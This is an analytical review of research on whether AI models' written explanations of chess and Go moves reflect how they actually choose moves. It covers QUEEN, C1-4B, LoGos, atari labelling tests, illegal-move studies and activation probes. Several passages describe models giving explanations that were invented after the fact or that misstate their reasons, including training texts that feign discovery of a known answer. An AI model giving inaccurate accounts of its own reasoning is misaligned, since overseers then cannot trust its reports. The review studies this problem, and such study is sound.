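None of the three measures tests whether the text gives the reason for the move. The rating depends only on the moves, and the substantiation score only on the predicted line. The judge compares the text with the board and Stockfish's analysis. If QUEEN read Leela's top move from the activations and then wrote an accurate analysis that played no part in the choice, it could get full marks on all three.

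### Where QUEEN's moves come from

The Princeton team ran one check on this possibility. They took 1,000 positions with at least five moves of nearly equal value and compared QUEEN's choice with Leela's. The two chose the same move in 46.2% of positions. In 39.1%, QUEEN chose another of Leela's top five moves, and in 14.7% it chose something else. The team concludes that QUEEN does not simply reproduce Leela's choice and attach an explanation afterwards.

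Disagreement with Leela is weak evidence for that. When several moves are almost equally good, Leela may favor one only narrowly, so even a slightly imprecise copy would often choose another. More importantly, QUEEN could choose its move independently of Leela and still invent the explanation.

To make the training data, the team gave Qwen the recommended move, which had already been chosen by comparing three numbers, and told it not to choose another even if the prose seemed to favour one. So the move was not chosen on the basis of the combined text. But the text summarises the lines behind the three numbers, so it is a fairly faithful account of that search.

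The finished QUEEN is given one position and writes its explanation in a single pass, without running the search. When it writes that one move is better than two others because of what follows, it is imitating texts that reported a real comparison. QUEEN may carry out a similar comparison internally, but it could also have learned to produce the move and the comparison separately.

The team also trained a variant that first learned from explanations designed to give the wrong reasons for the moves. A program searched for good moves using Stockfish's neural network, then described them with templates based on Stockfish's older, hand-written formula, which adds up features such as material, pawn structure and king safety. For example, it described a knight move as one that "centralizes the black knight" and leaves an enemy pawn undefended. Such descriptions may be true of the position, but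 the neural network that guided the search did not use the formula. The variant started at 2115 and reached 2497 after three further rounds, while the main version went from 1782 to 2346 over the same stages. A model can evidently become strong after learning from explanations that misstate why the moves were chosen.

QUEEN writes its prose before naming its best move, so the tests that Lanham and colleagues used would be easy to apply. Researchers could cut the prose short, or replace a strong reply in the predicted line with a weak one, and see whether the recommended move changes. The QUEEN paper reports no such test.

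### Pretending to discover the answer

C1-4B, the model that lost all 32 games, comes from an earlier attempt to teach a small language model to explain chess. In *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*, Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash a puzzle along with its tactical themes, its difficulty and Stockfish's solution. They told Gemini to write as though it were working out the solution itself, and to end at the right move without hinting that it had already seen it. They call this "feigned discovery".

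They then trained C1-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on about 40,000 of these texts and used reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final move. C1-4B solved 48.1% of 900 test puzzles, while Gemini 3 Flash solved 40.8% without being shown the answers. GPT-5 solved 76.7% and Gemini 3 Pro 75.4%.

The paper's abstract calls C1's explanations faithful, but C1 learned from texts describing a process that did not take place. Gemini had the move from the start, like Parfenova's players after they had seen the book's solution. C1's own reasoning may still be faithful, because C1 never received the solutions or hints and may actually use the steps that Gemini only described. In a smaller experiment, writing the texts as if Gemini were discovering the move raised the model's accuracy from 16.3% to 20.1%.

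Tang and colleagues themselves suspect that the texts fail to capture the logic of hard puzzles. Their evidence is that reinforcement learning raised accuracy on easier puzzles but lowered it on the hardest group, from 26% to 22%. That group has 100 puzzles, so the drop is only four puzzles. Accuracy on the second-hardest group rose from 30% to 39%, which doesn't fit their suspicion well.

A model can also solve such puzzles without writing any explanation. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Ethan Tang (2026) trained KinGPT, a tiny 25-million-parameter model, only on positions paired with the best move. KinGPT beat C1-4B on puzzles covering the same 20 themes. It learned from more than 13 million positions, far more than C1, so the result doesn't prove that C1's written reasoning has no effect on its moves. But C1's puzzle score can't be used as evidence that the reasoning helps it choose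 them.

### Testing an explanation by using it

Cui, Ling and Ng (2026), in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, judge a description of a chess strategy by how well a player does after reading it. They used Stockfish to work out the best moves in chess puzzles against several possible replies. A language model put this plan into words, and a human or machine player then tried to follow it.

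The player had to cope with more than the expected replies. At each turn, the researchers tried the opponent's three best moves, saw how the player answered each, and continued with the one that had gone worst. A description that covered only the main line would fail here. Their score is the estimated chance of winning from the final position:

| What the player received | o3 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
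| Position only | 62% | 20% |
| List of chess concepts | 61% | 32% |
| Description of Stockfish's plan by o3 | 81% | 58% |
| Stockfish's plan as raw data | 85% | 60% |

Perfect play would have scored 88%. The descriptions helped a lot, but naming the right concepts did not help o3. When o3 expanded the concepts into a full description, gpt-oss-120b's score rose to 48%, partly because o3 had added concrete moves of its own. Parfenova's results also suggested that chess vocabulary is a poor guide to good moves.

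Thirty students who tried puzzles from a chess book scored 44% without help, 53% with the book's descriptions and 51% with o3's. When the opponent made only the expected replies, o3's descriptions helped them more than the book's did. This suggests that o3 described the main line well but covered the alternatives less well.

Cui and colleagues call a description "faithful" if it preserves the engine's strategy well enough for a reader to find the intended moves. This standard is useful for teaching, but it does not test why the writer of the description, or the player who follows it, chose a move. A description could also meet the standard by listing the moves, which Parfenova's masking would have removed.

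### Good Go moves with poor commentary

Go is harder for language models than chess, partly because their training text contains less about it. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. Stones don't move once placed, but the opponent can capture them.

In *Mixing Expert Knowledge*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a language model called LoGos to choose Go moves and explain them. They had the Go engine KataGo analyse 10 million positions and turned its output into simple written analyses that followed several possible moves for a few turns each and compared their win rates. The training data also included 100,000 human comments and ordinary reasoning problems from mathematics and programming. In the reinforcement learning that followed, the reward depended on how highly KataGo ranked the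 move and how accurately LoGos predicted the move's win rate, but not on the commentary.

The larger version of LoGos chose one of KataGo's candidate moves in 88.6% of 1,000 test positions. A KataGo model that imitates top amateurs and professionals did so in 87.8%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 34.3%.

Amateur Go players then judged 226 of LoGos's answers:

| Explanation | Good move | Bad move |
|---|---|---|
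| Correct | 121 | 4 |
| Ambiguous | 60 | 1 |
| Incorrect | 37 | 3 |

Of the 218 good moves, 17% came with an incorrect explanation and another 28% with one that the players could not clearly call right or wrong. There were too few bad moves to tell whether their explanations were worse.

Some errors were only misused terms. LoGos correctly chose the point D17 but called it a "star point", the name for certain marked points on the board, the nearest of which is D16. It described another good move, F17, as a "knight's move" from a stone on D17, although F17 is two points away on the same line. A reader who knows Go could correct these errors and still follow the explanation.

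The vague explanations are worse for a learner. The purpose of a move at O4, for example, was to cut Black's stones apart and punish Black for overreaching, but LoGos wrote that it neutralised Black's attack and established "a solid base" in the corner. Much the same could be said of many moves. Nothing in the training discouraged such comments, and Ma and colleagues point out that no available language model understood Go terms well enough to grade them.

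LoGos also learned to include stage directions in its analysis. In one answer, it describes itself sitting upright, laughing and rolling a black stone between its fingers before choosing R8. The surrounding analysis comes from the same training, and it is much easier to mistake for a report of what happened inside the model than these obviously fictional actions are.

The written analyses seem to matter for learning. A model that Ma and colleagues first trained on bare moves stayed below 50% on the benchmark even after reinforcement learning, while one first trained on analyses with continuations and win rates reached 88%. The analyses may therefore have taught LoGos a way of comparing moves that it then uses in its own text. But Ma and colleagues did not test whether altering the finished model's text would change its moves.

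LoGos may well have explained one of its bad moves faithfully. After Black played at H8, LoGos wrote that it needed to respond there and did so, although H16, on another part of the board, was much better. Ma and colleagues suggest that LoGos had learned from its training games the common habit of answering the opponent nearby, which would match the reason it gave.

### Atari and sente

Deciding whether to answer nearby or play elsewhere is a central skill in Go, and players have words for it. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a *group*, and the empty points next to a group are its *liberties*. When an opponent fills the last liberty, the group comes off the board. A move that leaves an enemy group with exactly one liberty is called *atari*. Here Black (X) has put a white stone (O) in atari:

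```
. X .
X O .
. X .
```

White's only liberty is the point to the right. If any one of the three black stones were elsewhere, White would have two liberties and would not be in immediate danger.

A move is *sente* if the opponent has to answer it locally or suffer a serious loss. Atari is often sente because it threatens a capture, but if the threatened stones are worth little, the opponent can give them up and take a more valuable point elsewhere. Counting liberties is enough to identify atari, but judging whether a move is sente requires evaluating the whole board.

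Chen, Deng and Paullada (2026), in *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente*, used the two terms to test a language model's understanding. They selected positions from professional games and called the local move A and the important point elsewhere B. The positions are of three kinds, and the last two columns give KataGo's average win rates for the player to move:

| Position | Is A atari? | Must the opponent answer A? | Win rate after A | Win rate after B |
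|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Yes | Yes | 48.0% | 52.9% |
| Y | No | No | 4.6% | 48.6% |
| Z | Yes | No | 3.8% | 47.9% |

The 1,000 X positions each have a matching Y position that differs only in where one stone stands. In one example of X, Black's move A threatens five white stones. White has to save them, and Black can then play B as well. In the matching Y position, moving one black stone gives the white group an extra liberty, so White can ignore A and play elsewhere, and Black's chance of winning drops to about 3%. In one of the 500 separate Z positions, A threatens only two white stones, and White gains more by abandoning them.

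### Moving one stone

Chen and colleagues tested the smaller version of LoGos after training it further on Go terms, human comments and KataGo's win rates. For each candidate move, it had to give a term and predict the win rate. Its labels for A in the 1,000 pairs were as follows:

| Label in X | Label in Y | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Atari | Not atari (both correct) | 14.6% |
| Atari | Atari | 58.1% |
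| Not atari | Not atari | 25.8% |
| Not atari | Atari (both wrong) | 1.5% |

Flipping a coin for each position would get both labels right in 25% of pairs. The model did worse because it gave both positions the same label in 84% of pairs, although the correct labels always differ. When its label changed, it nearly always changed in the right direction. So moving the stone sometimes affects the model's label, but usually doesn't.

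The model would have scored much higher on a test with X positions alone. It recognised atari in 73% of them, and it correctly labelled B as not atari in both positions of 92% of pairs. It seems to have learned roughly what atari looks like, a group with few liberties near the move, without reliably checking that exactly one is left. It also did worse on larger groups, where there is more to count, recognising atari 69.8% of the time for groups of two stones and 58.0% for groups of five or more.

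The win rates are harder to use because the model's predictions were usually close to 0% or 100%. In its training data, 45% of the win rates were below 1% or above 99%. The researchers therefore counted a preference between two moves only when the model put one above 50% and the other below. This left 87 of the 1,000 Y positions and 45 of the 500 Z positions, so about nine-tenths of the comparisons provide no evidence about the model's preferences.

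The model preferred the good move B in only 17 of those 87 Y positions, and in 21 of 45 in Z. It was much better at rejecting C, an obviously bad move that the researchers added for comparison. It ranked C below the better alternatives in about 90% to 97% of the countable cases.

### False labels that fit the preference

The labels and preferences were related. In Y, where A is never atari, the model preferred A in 90.8% of the countable cases in which it had called A atari, and in 50.0% of those in which it had not. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of positions:

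| Label for A in Y | Preferred A (bad move) | Preferred B (good move) |
|---|---|---|
| Atari (false) | 59 | 6 |
| Not atari (true) | 11 | 11 |

The difference is too large to be chance, even with so few cases. The same pattern appeared in Z, where A is atari but playing it is a mistake. There the model preferred A in 73.1% of the cases where it labelled the move atari and 26.3% of those where it did not.

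In the 59 cases at the top left, the label is false but fits the model's preference. If the model overvalued A because it misjudged the liberties, "A is atari" would be a faithful explanation of its mistake. In the 11 cases below, the model correctly labelled A as not atari and still preferred it, so something else must account for the preference. A fact check would mark the 59 labels wrong and the 11 right, even though the false labels are more useful for predicting what the model will do.

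The six cases at the top right resemble the good LoGos moves with incorrect commentary, because the model preferred the right move even though it was wrong about the board. Grading only the moves would miss the problem in these six cases, and grading only the terminology would miss the problem in the 11 cases.

Chen and colleagues describe this only as an association. The label may influence the win rate, or a favorable evaluation of the move may make the model more likely to call it atari. The same misreading of the board could also cause both. They tested only one model, after one course of training, so the pattern may not hold for others.

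Researchers could easily test whether the label influences the model's evaluation. They could insert "atari" or "not atari" before the model predicts a win rate, regardless of what it would have said, and see whether the prediction changes. If it doesn't, the label could still be an accurate sign of the misreading that produced the preference, but researchers would have to look for that misreading in the model's activations.

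## Illegal moves and play outside known openings

In Go, Chen and colleagues could not tell whether their model gave false labels because it had misread the board. Illegal moves in chess can be easier to interpret. If a model tries to move a rook from an empty square, it has very probably misread the board.

Legality is a cleaner test than move quality because the rules of chess are the same in every position. A drop in move quality on an unfamiliar board may only mean that good moves are harder to find there. Illegal moves can still become more common if more of the rules matter in the unfamiliar positions, which complicates the largest study of the question.

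### Four kinds of illegal move

In the back-rank position, White has a king on g1, a rook on d1 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. A model could fail to give a legal move for White in four ways:

| Error | Example | Possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Misread board | Moving a rook from e1 to e8, although e1 is empty | The model has a piece on the wrong square |
| Wrong piece movement | Moving the rook diagonally from d1 to g4 | The model has the rule wrong, or takes the rook for a queen |
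| Ignored check | Playing Rd8 when a black rook on e1 is giving check | The model misses the attack, or does not apply the rule about check |
| Bad output format | Writing `e8q`, with no starting square | Often nothing to do with the board |

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) sorted the illegal moves of small chess-playing networks into seven types. They clearly attribute only two types, moving from an empty square and moving an opponent's piece, to a misread board. Most of the others could also come from not knowing the rules or from losing track of the earlier moves, so the type of an illegal move doesn't always identify its cause.

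*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) shows a position in which three models each chose a different illegal move. White was in check and had a pawn on b7, one step from promotion. GPT-3.5 promoted the pawn and GPT-5 captured on d4 with a knight, but neither move got White out of check. GPT-4o moved the pawn from b7 to g7, which a rook could do but a pawn can't.

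### Known openings, random moves and random pieces

That position comes from an experiment on how models play as positions become less familiar. Pleiss and colleagues used three groups of 500 positions:

- **Known openings.** Each position occurs at least 1,000 times in a Lichess database of more than 2.7 million games by strong players. The researchers searched outward from the starting position, so nearly all the pieces are still on the board.
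- **Random legal moves.** Each side makes ten random legal moves from the starting position. The researchers discarded any result that was in the database.
- **Random placements.** A program puts both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares. The position must be valid, so no pawn can stand on the first row, for example.

Nobody outside the companies knows exactly which positions the models saw in training. The researchers assume the models saw common openings and almost certainly didn't see random placements.

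They scored each move with a capped centipawn loss:

loss = min(max(0, evaluation before − evaluation after), 1000)

If a move turns a winning position into a forced mate for the opponent, the cap limits the loss to 1,000. An illegal move also counts as 1,000, because the researchers treat it as losing the game.

In one well-known opening position, GPT-4o chose a standard pawn move that lost 13 centipawns, and GPT-5 chose an older, slightly inferior knight move that lost 43. GPT-3.5 tried an illegal queen move and received the full penalty of 1,000. A program that picked legal moves at random happened to choose Stockfish's top move. Luck can decide the result in a single position, which is a good reason to use 500.

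The researchers tested GPT-5 with minimal and with moderate reasoning, and Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6 at their lowest reasoning settings. They also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which have no reasoning setting. Each model received the position in FEN and had to give a move in two notations, then a reason for it in at most three sentences.

| Model | Illegal: openings | Illegal: random moves | Illegal: random placements | Loss: openings | Loss: random moves | Loss: random placements |
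|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8% | 82.4% | 95.8% | 648 | 893 | 989 |
| GPT-4o | 14.4% | 28.0% | 67.6% | 175 | 514 | 849 |
| GPT-5, minimal | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% | 56 | 441 | 838 |
| GPT-5, moderate | 0% | 0% | 12.4% | 9 | 70 | 287 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% | 14 | 207 | 729 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% | 35 | 434 | 830 |

The GPT rows use the moves given in UCI notation, and the other two rows use ordinary chess notation. The choice of notation changes some rates by several percentage points but does not change the overall pattern.

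Every model did worst on the random placements. Much of the average loss on these positions comes from the penalty for illegal moves, which is why most of the GPT models scored worse than a program that picks random legal moves. But the models' legal moves were also worse. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5's legal moves lost an average of 26 centipawns in openings, 292 after random moves and 537 in random placements. In random placements, none of the GPT models without substantial reasoning beat random legal moves, even when the researchers ignored illegal ones.

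Move quality is weaker evidence of memorisation than these numbers suggest, because mistakes lose less in openings. A random legal move there loses only about 100 centipawns. The researchers also tested Leela Chess Zero, the engine inside QUEEN, which learned by playing against itself and was trained on no human games. It made no illegal moves, but its average loss ranged from 4 to 54 centipawns across the three groups, a ratio of about 14. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning lost about 16 times as much in random placements as in openings. Leela's training also included few boards with randomly placed pieces, so the comparison can't separate the effects of difficulty and unfamiliarity. It does show that a large ratio is possible without any memorised human openings.

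Good opening play is therefore poor evidence that a model's stated reason produced its move. The pawn move that GPT-4o chose attacks a bishop, and many books give that reason for it. When pieces are placed at random, a model can't recall both the move and the reason from a book, but models with little reasoning made so few legal moves in those positions that most of their explanations would be for illegal moves.

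### How often the king is in check

Ten pieces on random squares often attack the enemy king, so the side to move is in check in 270 of the 500 random placements (54.0%), compared with 17 of the positions after random moves (3.4%) and 2 of the openings (0.4%).

A player in check has to move the king, capture the attacker or block the attack, so most ordinary moves are illegal. A model that overlooks the check will probably choose an illegal move, even if it tracks every piece correctly and applies the rules for how each one moves. This restriction hardly ever mattered in the openings, but it applies in more than half of these positions.

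In an appendix, Pleiss and colleagues report that positions with check account for 57% to 97% of illegal moves when pieces are placed randomly, depending on the model. Without check, illegal moves still become more common as positions become stranger, but the rise is smaller. Among positions without check, GPT-4o made illegal moves in 32.7% of those reached by random legal moves and 51.7% of those with randomly placed pieces.

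GPT-5 with moderate reasoning made illegal moves in 21.9% of the random placements with check (roughly 59 of 270) and 0.9% of those without (roughly 2 of 230), so almost none of the rise remains when positions with check are excluded. Given some time to reason, the model could apply the rules to very strange boards as long as its king wasn't under attack.

The researchers call the illegal moves their most robust evidence that models fail to generalise, and argue that judging legality is no harder in the random placements. Their figures for check make that argument hard to accept. Ignoring a check is a serious mistake, and GPT-4o's 51.7% shows that check was not its only problem. But with only two opening positions that involve check, the experiment can't show whether models overlook checks because a position is unfamiliar or would overlook them anywhere. Researchers could easily collect a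 few hundred familiar positions in which the side to move is in check, because many well-known openings include an early bishop check.

Bad formatting also inflates Claude Opus 4.6's illegal-move rate on random placements. Its answers were limited to 1,024 tokens, and in 200 of the 500 positions it reached the limit after starting to reason in free text instead of using the required format. A cut-off answer counted as illegal unless it contained a legal move. Such answers make up more than half of Claude's illegal moves in this group. Its illegal-move rate on the other 300 positions was 54.3%, although the cut-off answers may have come from harder positions.

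People would probably not fail in this way, but nobody has tested them on these positions. Pleiss and colleagues cite an experiment in which players had to detect a double check, with letters in place of the usual piece symbols. Novices and experts both took longer but made errors less than 1% of the time. However, detecting one kind of attack is much easier than choosing a legal move on a crowded board.

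### What more reasoning changed

Moderate reasoning cut GPT-5's average loss by 72%. By comparison, the loss fell by 43% from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, even though the two models came out more than two years apart.

Pleiss and colleagues nevertheless conclude that reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation. They point out that the improvement per token shrinks as positions become less familiar. GPT-5 used about 3,400 tokens on an average opening position and 17,000 on a random placement. The researchers divided the percentage reduction in loss by the number of tokens, in thousands:

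Openings: 77.2% / 3.43 = 22.5% per 1,000 tokens

Random placements: 64.7% / 16.95 = 3.8% per 1,000 tokens

This measure could hardly have given a different result. A loss can't fall by more than 100%, so at 17,000 tokens even perfect play would score only 5.9%. The score mostly reflects that GPT-5 wrote more about harder positions.

They also note that reasoning widened the relative gap, since GPT-5's loss in random placements went from 16 to 25 times its loss in openings. Both losses fell sharply, but the ratio grew because the loss in openings was already close to zero. The 65% reduction in random placements is more informative, because it is hard to explain as better recall when there was probably very little to recall.

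### Positions that cannot occur

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether models read the board correctly. They gave six models 500 positions that break the rules, for example with two white kings or a white pawn on the first row. In the prompt, they told the models to check for such violations and to return no evaluation if they found one.

The models rejected between 44.2% and 96.0% of the positions, with DeepSeek Chat doing worst. It gave White a winning evaluation of 10,000 centipawns on one board with a white pawn on g1, a square no white pawn can reach. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected the same board and named the pawn as the reason.

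A high rejection rate is only useful if the model also accepts legal positions, since a model that rejected everything would score 100%. Hu and colleagues did not pair their illegal positions with legal ones, but another of their experiments provides a rough check. They altered legal positions in ways that shouldn't affect the evaluation, or should only reverse its sign:

- **Rotation.** The board turns by 180°, so a piece on a1 moves to h8. The positions have no pawns, because pawns move in only one direction.
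- **Mirror.** Left and right change places.
- **Colour swap.** White and Black exchange roles, so an advantage of +200 for White should become −200.
- **Text description.** A list of the pieces and their squares replaces the FEN.

A pair counted as consistent if its two evaluations agreed to within 300 centipawns, after adjusting for the reversed sign in the colour swap. Refusals, failed calls and claims of a forced mate did not count as consistent.

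| Model | Illegal positions rejected | Consistent: rotation | Consistent: mirror | Consistent: colour swap | Consistent: text description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.0% | 3.6% | 27.2% | 32.2% | 59.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 90.0% | 2.8% | 73.2% | 71.0% | 97.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.2% | 3.2% | 65.2% | 75.4% | 94.4% |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 74.0% | 9.0% | 71.0% | 50.0% | 88.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 55.6% | 10.6% | 42.8% | 34.0% | 54.2% |
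| DeepSeek Chat | 44.2% | 1.6% | 76.0% | 77.4% | 93.0% |

Every model failed badly on rotated positions, and their error messages suggest that they misread the board. The six models together refused to evaluate 1,367 rotated positions, compared with 355 of the same positions before rotation. In 818 of these refusals, the model wrote that one side had more than one king, although each side had exactly one in every position. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, reported white kings on both d1 and e1.

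Grok 4.1 Fast had the most trouble telling legal positions from illegal ones. It evaluated 222 of the 500 illegal boards, and in 387 of the 500 rotated pairs it refused to evaluate at least one position, although both were legal.

Rotation makes the FEN look very unusual, since White's pieces end up where Black's usually are. The white king stood on one of the last two rows in 444 of the 500 rotated positions. Hu and colleagues suspect that models rely on how the text usually looks and so misread the rotated version. But the positions were already odd before rotation, because the researchers made them by playing random moves and then removing all the pawns. The experiment would be worth repeating with pawnless endgames from real games.

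### Nearly identical texts

A small change in a FEN can completely change the evaluation, as in the variants of the back-rank position. The Lichess blog post *Can LLMs like ChatGPT Understand Chess?* describes a test that uses such near-identical FENs. The test comes from an earlier version of the study by Hu and colleagues.

Each pair consists of a position and the position after one random legal move. The researchers kept pairs whose piece descriptions were at least 90% similar and whose Stockfish evaluations differed by at least 80 centipawns. They compared how much the model's evaluation changed with how much Stockfish's did. On average, the two changes differed by 298 centipawns for GPT-5.1, the best result, and 767 for Grok 4.1 Fast, the worst.

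These numbers are hard to interpret because the score ignores direction. If White's position improves by 200 centipawns and the model lowers its evaluation by 200, the error is zero. The test therefore can't show whether a model understood what the move did.

The blog post is also misleading about the rotation results. It reports that ChatGPT's evaluation shifts by about 25 pawns and that ChatGPT makes the most errors overall. The later version of the paper still gives GPT-5.1 the largest average shift, but explains that the averages left out most of the other models' failures. GPT-5.1 usually returned two ordinary numbers that disagreed, while the others often refused to answer or claimed a forced mate. GPT-5.1's share of consistent pairs was about as low as Claude's and Gemini's.

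### Full games with a list of legal moves

Some benchmarks remove much of the difficulty by letting models see which moves are legal. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 50 models against an opponent that moved at random. Before each move, a model could request the board and a list of legal moves.

Many models still couldn't finish a game. Among models without special training for reasoning, 71.9% of games ended because the model failed to follow the instructions, compared with 24.4% for reasoning models. Of these failures, 62.1% were answers that the software couldn't interpret and 37.9% were illegal moves. Some models chose an illegal move even after receiving the full list of legal ones.

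The formatting problem hid some of Gemini 2.5 Pro's chess ability. Its score against the random opponent rose from 41.9% to 78.9%, and every game finished normally, when the researchers added other models to suggest moves and a GPT-4.1 model to write the final answer. In a benchmark that counts every unusable answer as an illegal move, these formatting failures would have looked like a poor grasp of the rules.

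Kolasani and colleagues also removed the list of legal moves for two reasoning models. Grok 3 Mini's score fell from 63.3% to 36.7%, while o4-mini's fell less, from 95.0% to 86.7%. So o4-mini mostly managed without the list, at least against such a weak opponent.

*SPIN-Bench* (2025) reports that models make more illegal moves in Connect Four and chess than in tic-tac-toe. This comparison is less useful because chess has harder rules than tic-tac-toe.

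### Small networks trained only on chess

Models don't always make many illegal moves in unfamiliar positions. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network with 270 million parameters on more than 500 million positions and Stockfish's preferred moves. They removed every position in which a side had more pieces of one type than it starts with, such as three white queens, or had two bishops on squares of the same colour.

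All the network's moves were legal in familiar kinds of positions, and 97% to 98% were legal in positions like those removed from training. On the hardest boards, which had up to 15 white knights and four white rooks, 90.2% were legal. But the moves on these boards were very poor, matching Stockfish's first choice in only 2% of positions, compared with 56.3% in ordinary ones.

The network had evidently learned much more about how pieces move than about what to do with them on such a board. The result is not directly comparable with those from the random placements of Pleiss and colleagues. On the hardest boards Black had only a king, so White could never be in check. White also had many pieces to move, which makes it easier to find a legal move.

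Balogh and Jelasity trained networks on lists of moves, and those with the most training data made legal moves at least 99.75% of the time in ordinary test games. The researchers then had each network play against an opponent that always chose the legal move most likely to provoke an illegal reply.

One network was trained on 16 million human games. When games began with moves from its training data, an opponent trying to make it play an illegal move succeeded in about 39% of them. When games began with 30 random legal moves by each player, that opponent succeeded in 86%. An opponent that moved at random succeeded in 11% of games after the familiar openings and about half after the random ones. The random openings were also longer, which gave the network more moves to keep track of, so unfamiliarity may not explain the whole increase.

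These results show that a model can have large gaps even if it very rarely makes illegal moves in ordinary games, and that gaps remain in networks trained only on chess.

### Older models and quick answers

Most of these results come from models that have since been replaced, and many come from models that answered with little or no reasoning. *SPIN-Bench* appeared in March 2025, and the strongest model in LLM Chess was OpenAI's o3. Hu and colleagues collected the models' answers in late November 2025, and only Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned before answering. Pleiss and colleagues tested more recent models but let only GPT-5 reason at length, and only at the moderate setting.

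Reasoning models seem to know the rules much better than the highest error rates suggest. *Can LLMs like ChatGPT Understand Chess?* reports that GPT-5 scored 97% on rule questions in another benchmark when it could reason first. Gemini 3.1 Pro has since reached a rating of 2201 in full games. Nobody appears to have repeated the tests with random placements or impossible positions on the leading models of late 2026, so it is unclear how much of the problem remains.

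### Reasons built on a misread board

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly reported white kings on d1 and e1, but the report is consistent with its refusal. The prompt told it to refuse illegal positions, so if it had read two white kings, it was correct to refuse. Like the false atari labels in Go, the statement may be wrong about the board and still give the model's actual reason.

The claim about the kings may also be an invention. The required format put the error message after the evaluation, so Claude had already declined to give a number when it named the kings. Perhaps the rotated text just looked wrong, and Claude then supplied a standard violation. Extra kings were the first violation on the prompt's list. Researchers could ask the model in a separate conversation what stands on d1 and e1. If it put a king on both squares every time, the misreading would be much more plausible, although the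 model might read the board differently when given a different task.

An illegal move can also help test whether a model's explanation matches its play. Suppose a model moves a rook from e1 when the rook is on d1. If it explains that "the rook on e1 takes the open file", the explanation contains the same mistake as the move, which is some evidence that both come from the same misreading. If it correctly mentions the rook on d1, the explanation conflicts with the move, which requires a rook on e1.

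Pleiss and colleagues have published the data for such a comparison, since every model had to give a short reason after its move, but they did not analyse the reasons. Software could work out which piece each illegal move requires on its starting square, and check whether the explanation puts that piece there.

Ignored checks are harder to spot in an explanation. A model that promotes a pawn instead of answering a check might write that the pawn is one step from becoming a queen. That is true, and it may be why the model chose the move. The explanation omits the check, but a model that never detected the check couldn't have reported it.

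A model can also describe the current board correctly and lose track of it later. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026), which evaluates chess commentary, separates errors about the position from lines of play that contain an illegal move. *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation* (2026) reports that training on commentary greatly reduced misreadings of the position, but tracking the board over longer sequences remained a weakness. An accurate description of the current position is therefore little evidence that the model is still tracking the board correctly three moves into its own analysis. To find out which board the model is using, researchers have to look at its activations, as *From States to Dynamics* (2026) does for rule violations in OthelloGPT, a small network trained on the board game Othello.

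## Reading the board from a model's activations

A chess-playing language model has no separate board to inspect, so researchers look for the position in its activations, the thousands of numbers it computes while processing text. If the position is there, a linear probe may be able to read it, and researchers can compare that reading with the real board and with the model's explanation. Most of the work so far uses small networks that output moves and explain nothing. This work shows what a probe can establish and how easily people can overrate a high probe score.

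### Thirteen scores for every square

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two small networks on 16 million Lichess games written as plain text, such as `1.e4 e5 2.Nf3`. The networks learned only to predict the next character and never received a board or the rules. The larger one, with 50 million parameters, made legal moves 99.8% of the time and won 64% of its games against the weakest setting of Stockfish 16. In a sample of 100 games, every game differed from all the training games by the tenth turn, so the network was not replaying old games.

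To test whether the network tracked the position, Karvonen trained a separate probe for each of the 64 squares. A square has 13 possible states: it is empty, or it holds one of six types of piece in one of two colours. The probe for one square is

P = softmax(A · W)

Here A is a list of 512 activations from one layer of the network, and W is a table of weights with 512 rows and 13 columns. Multiplying them gives one score per state. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

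probability of a state = e^(its score) / (sum of e^(score) over all 13 states)

Suppose the probe for d1 gives "white rook" a score of 4, "empty" 1 and "white queen" 0, and the other ten scores are low enough to ignore. The exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, so the probe gives a white rook a probability of 54.6 / 58.3, or about 94%.

Software replays each game to determine what is on each square, and training adjusts the weights in W until the probe's predictions match. The network's own weights stay fixed. Karvonen used 10,000 games to train the probes and another 10,000 to test them. The best probes identified 99.6% of squares correctly. Probes trained on a copy of the network with random weights still identified 74.7% correctly, because many squares are easy to guess.

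The probe has to be simple for this result to mean much. A powerful classifier could compute the position from the moves by itself, so its success would show little about the network. A linear probe can only add up weighted activations, and no weighted sum of the moves gives the position, so the network must have done most of the computation.

Karvonen also found that the network estimates how strong the players are, which helps it predict their moves. A probe on its activations could tell players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a random network. When games began with 20 random moves, the network won 16.7% of them, but adding a "high skill" direction to its activations raised this to 43.2%. Karvonen suggests that the random moves led the network to predict the moves of weak players. If so, a faithful explanation of one of its bad moves would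 be that weak players were likely to make it.

### Black and white, or mine and yours

The method comes from earlier work on Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can therefore change colour many times without anyone playing on its square again.

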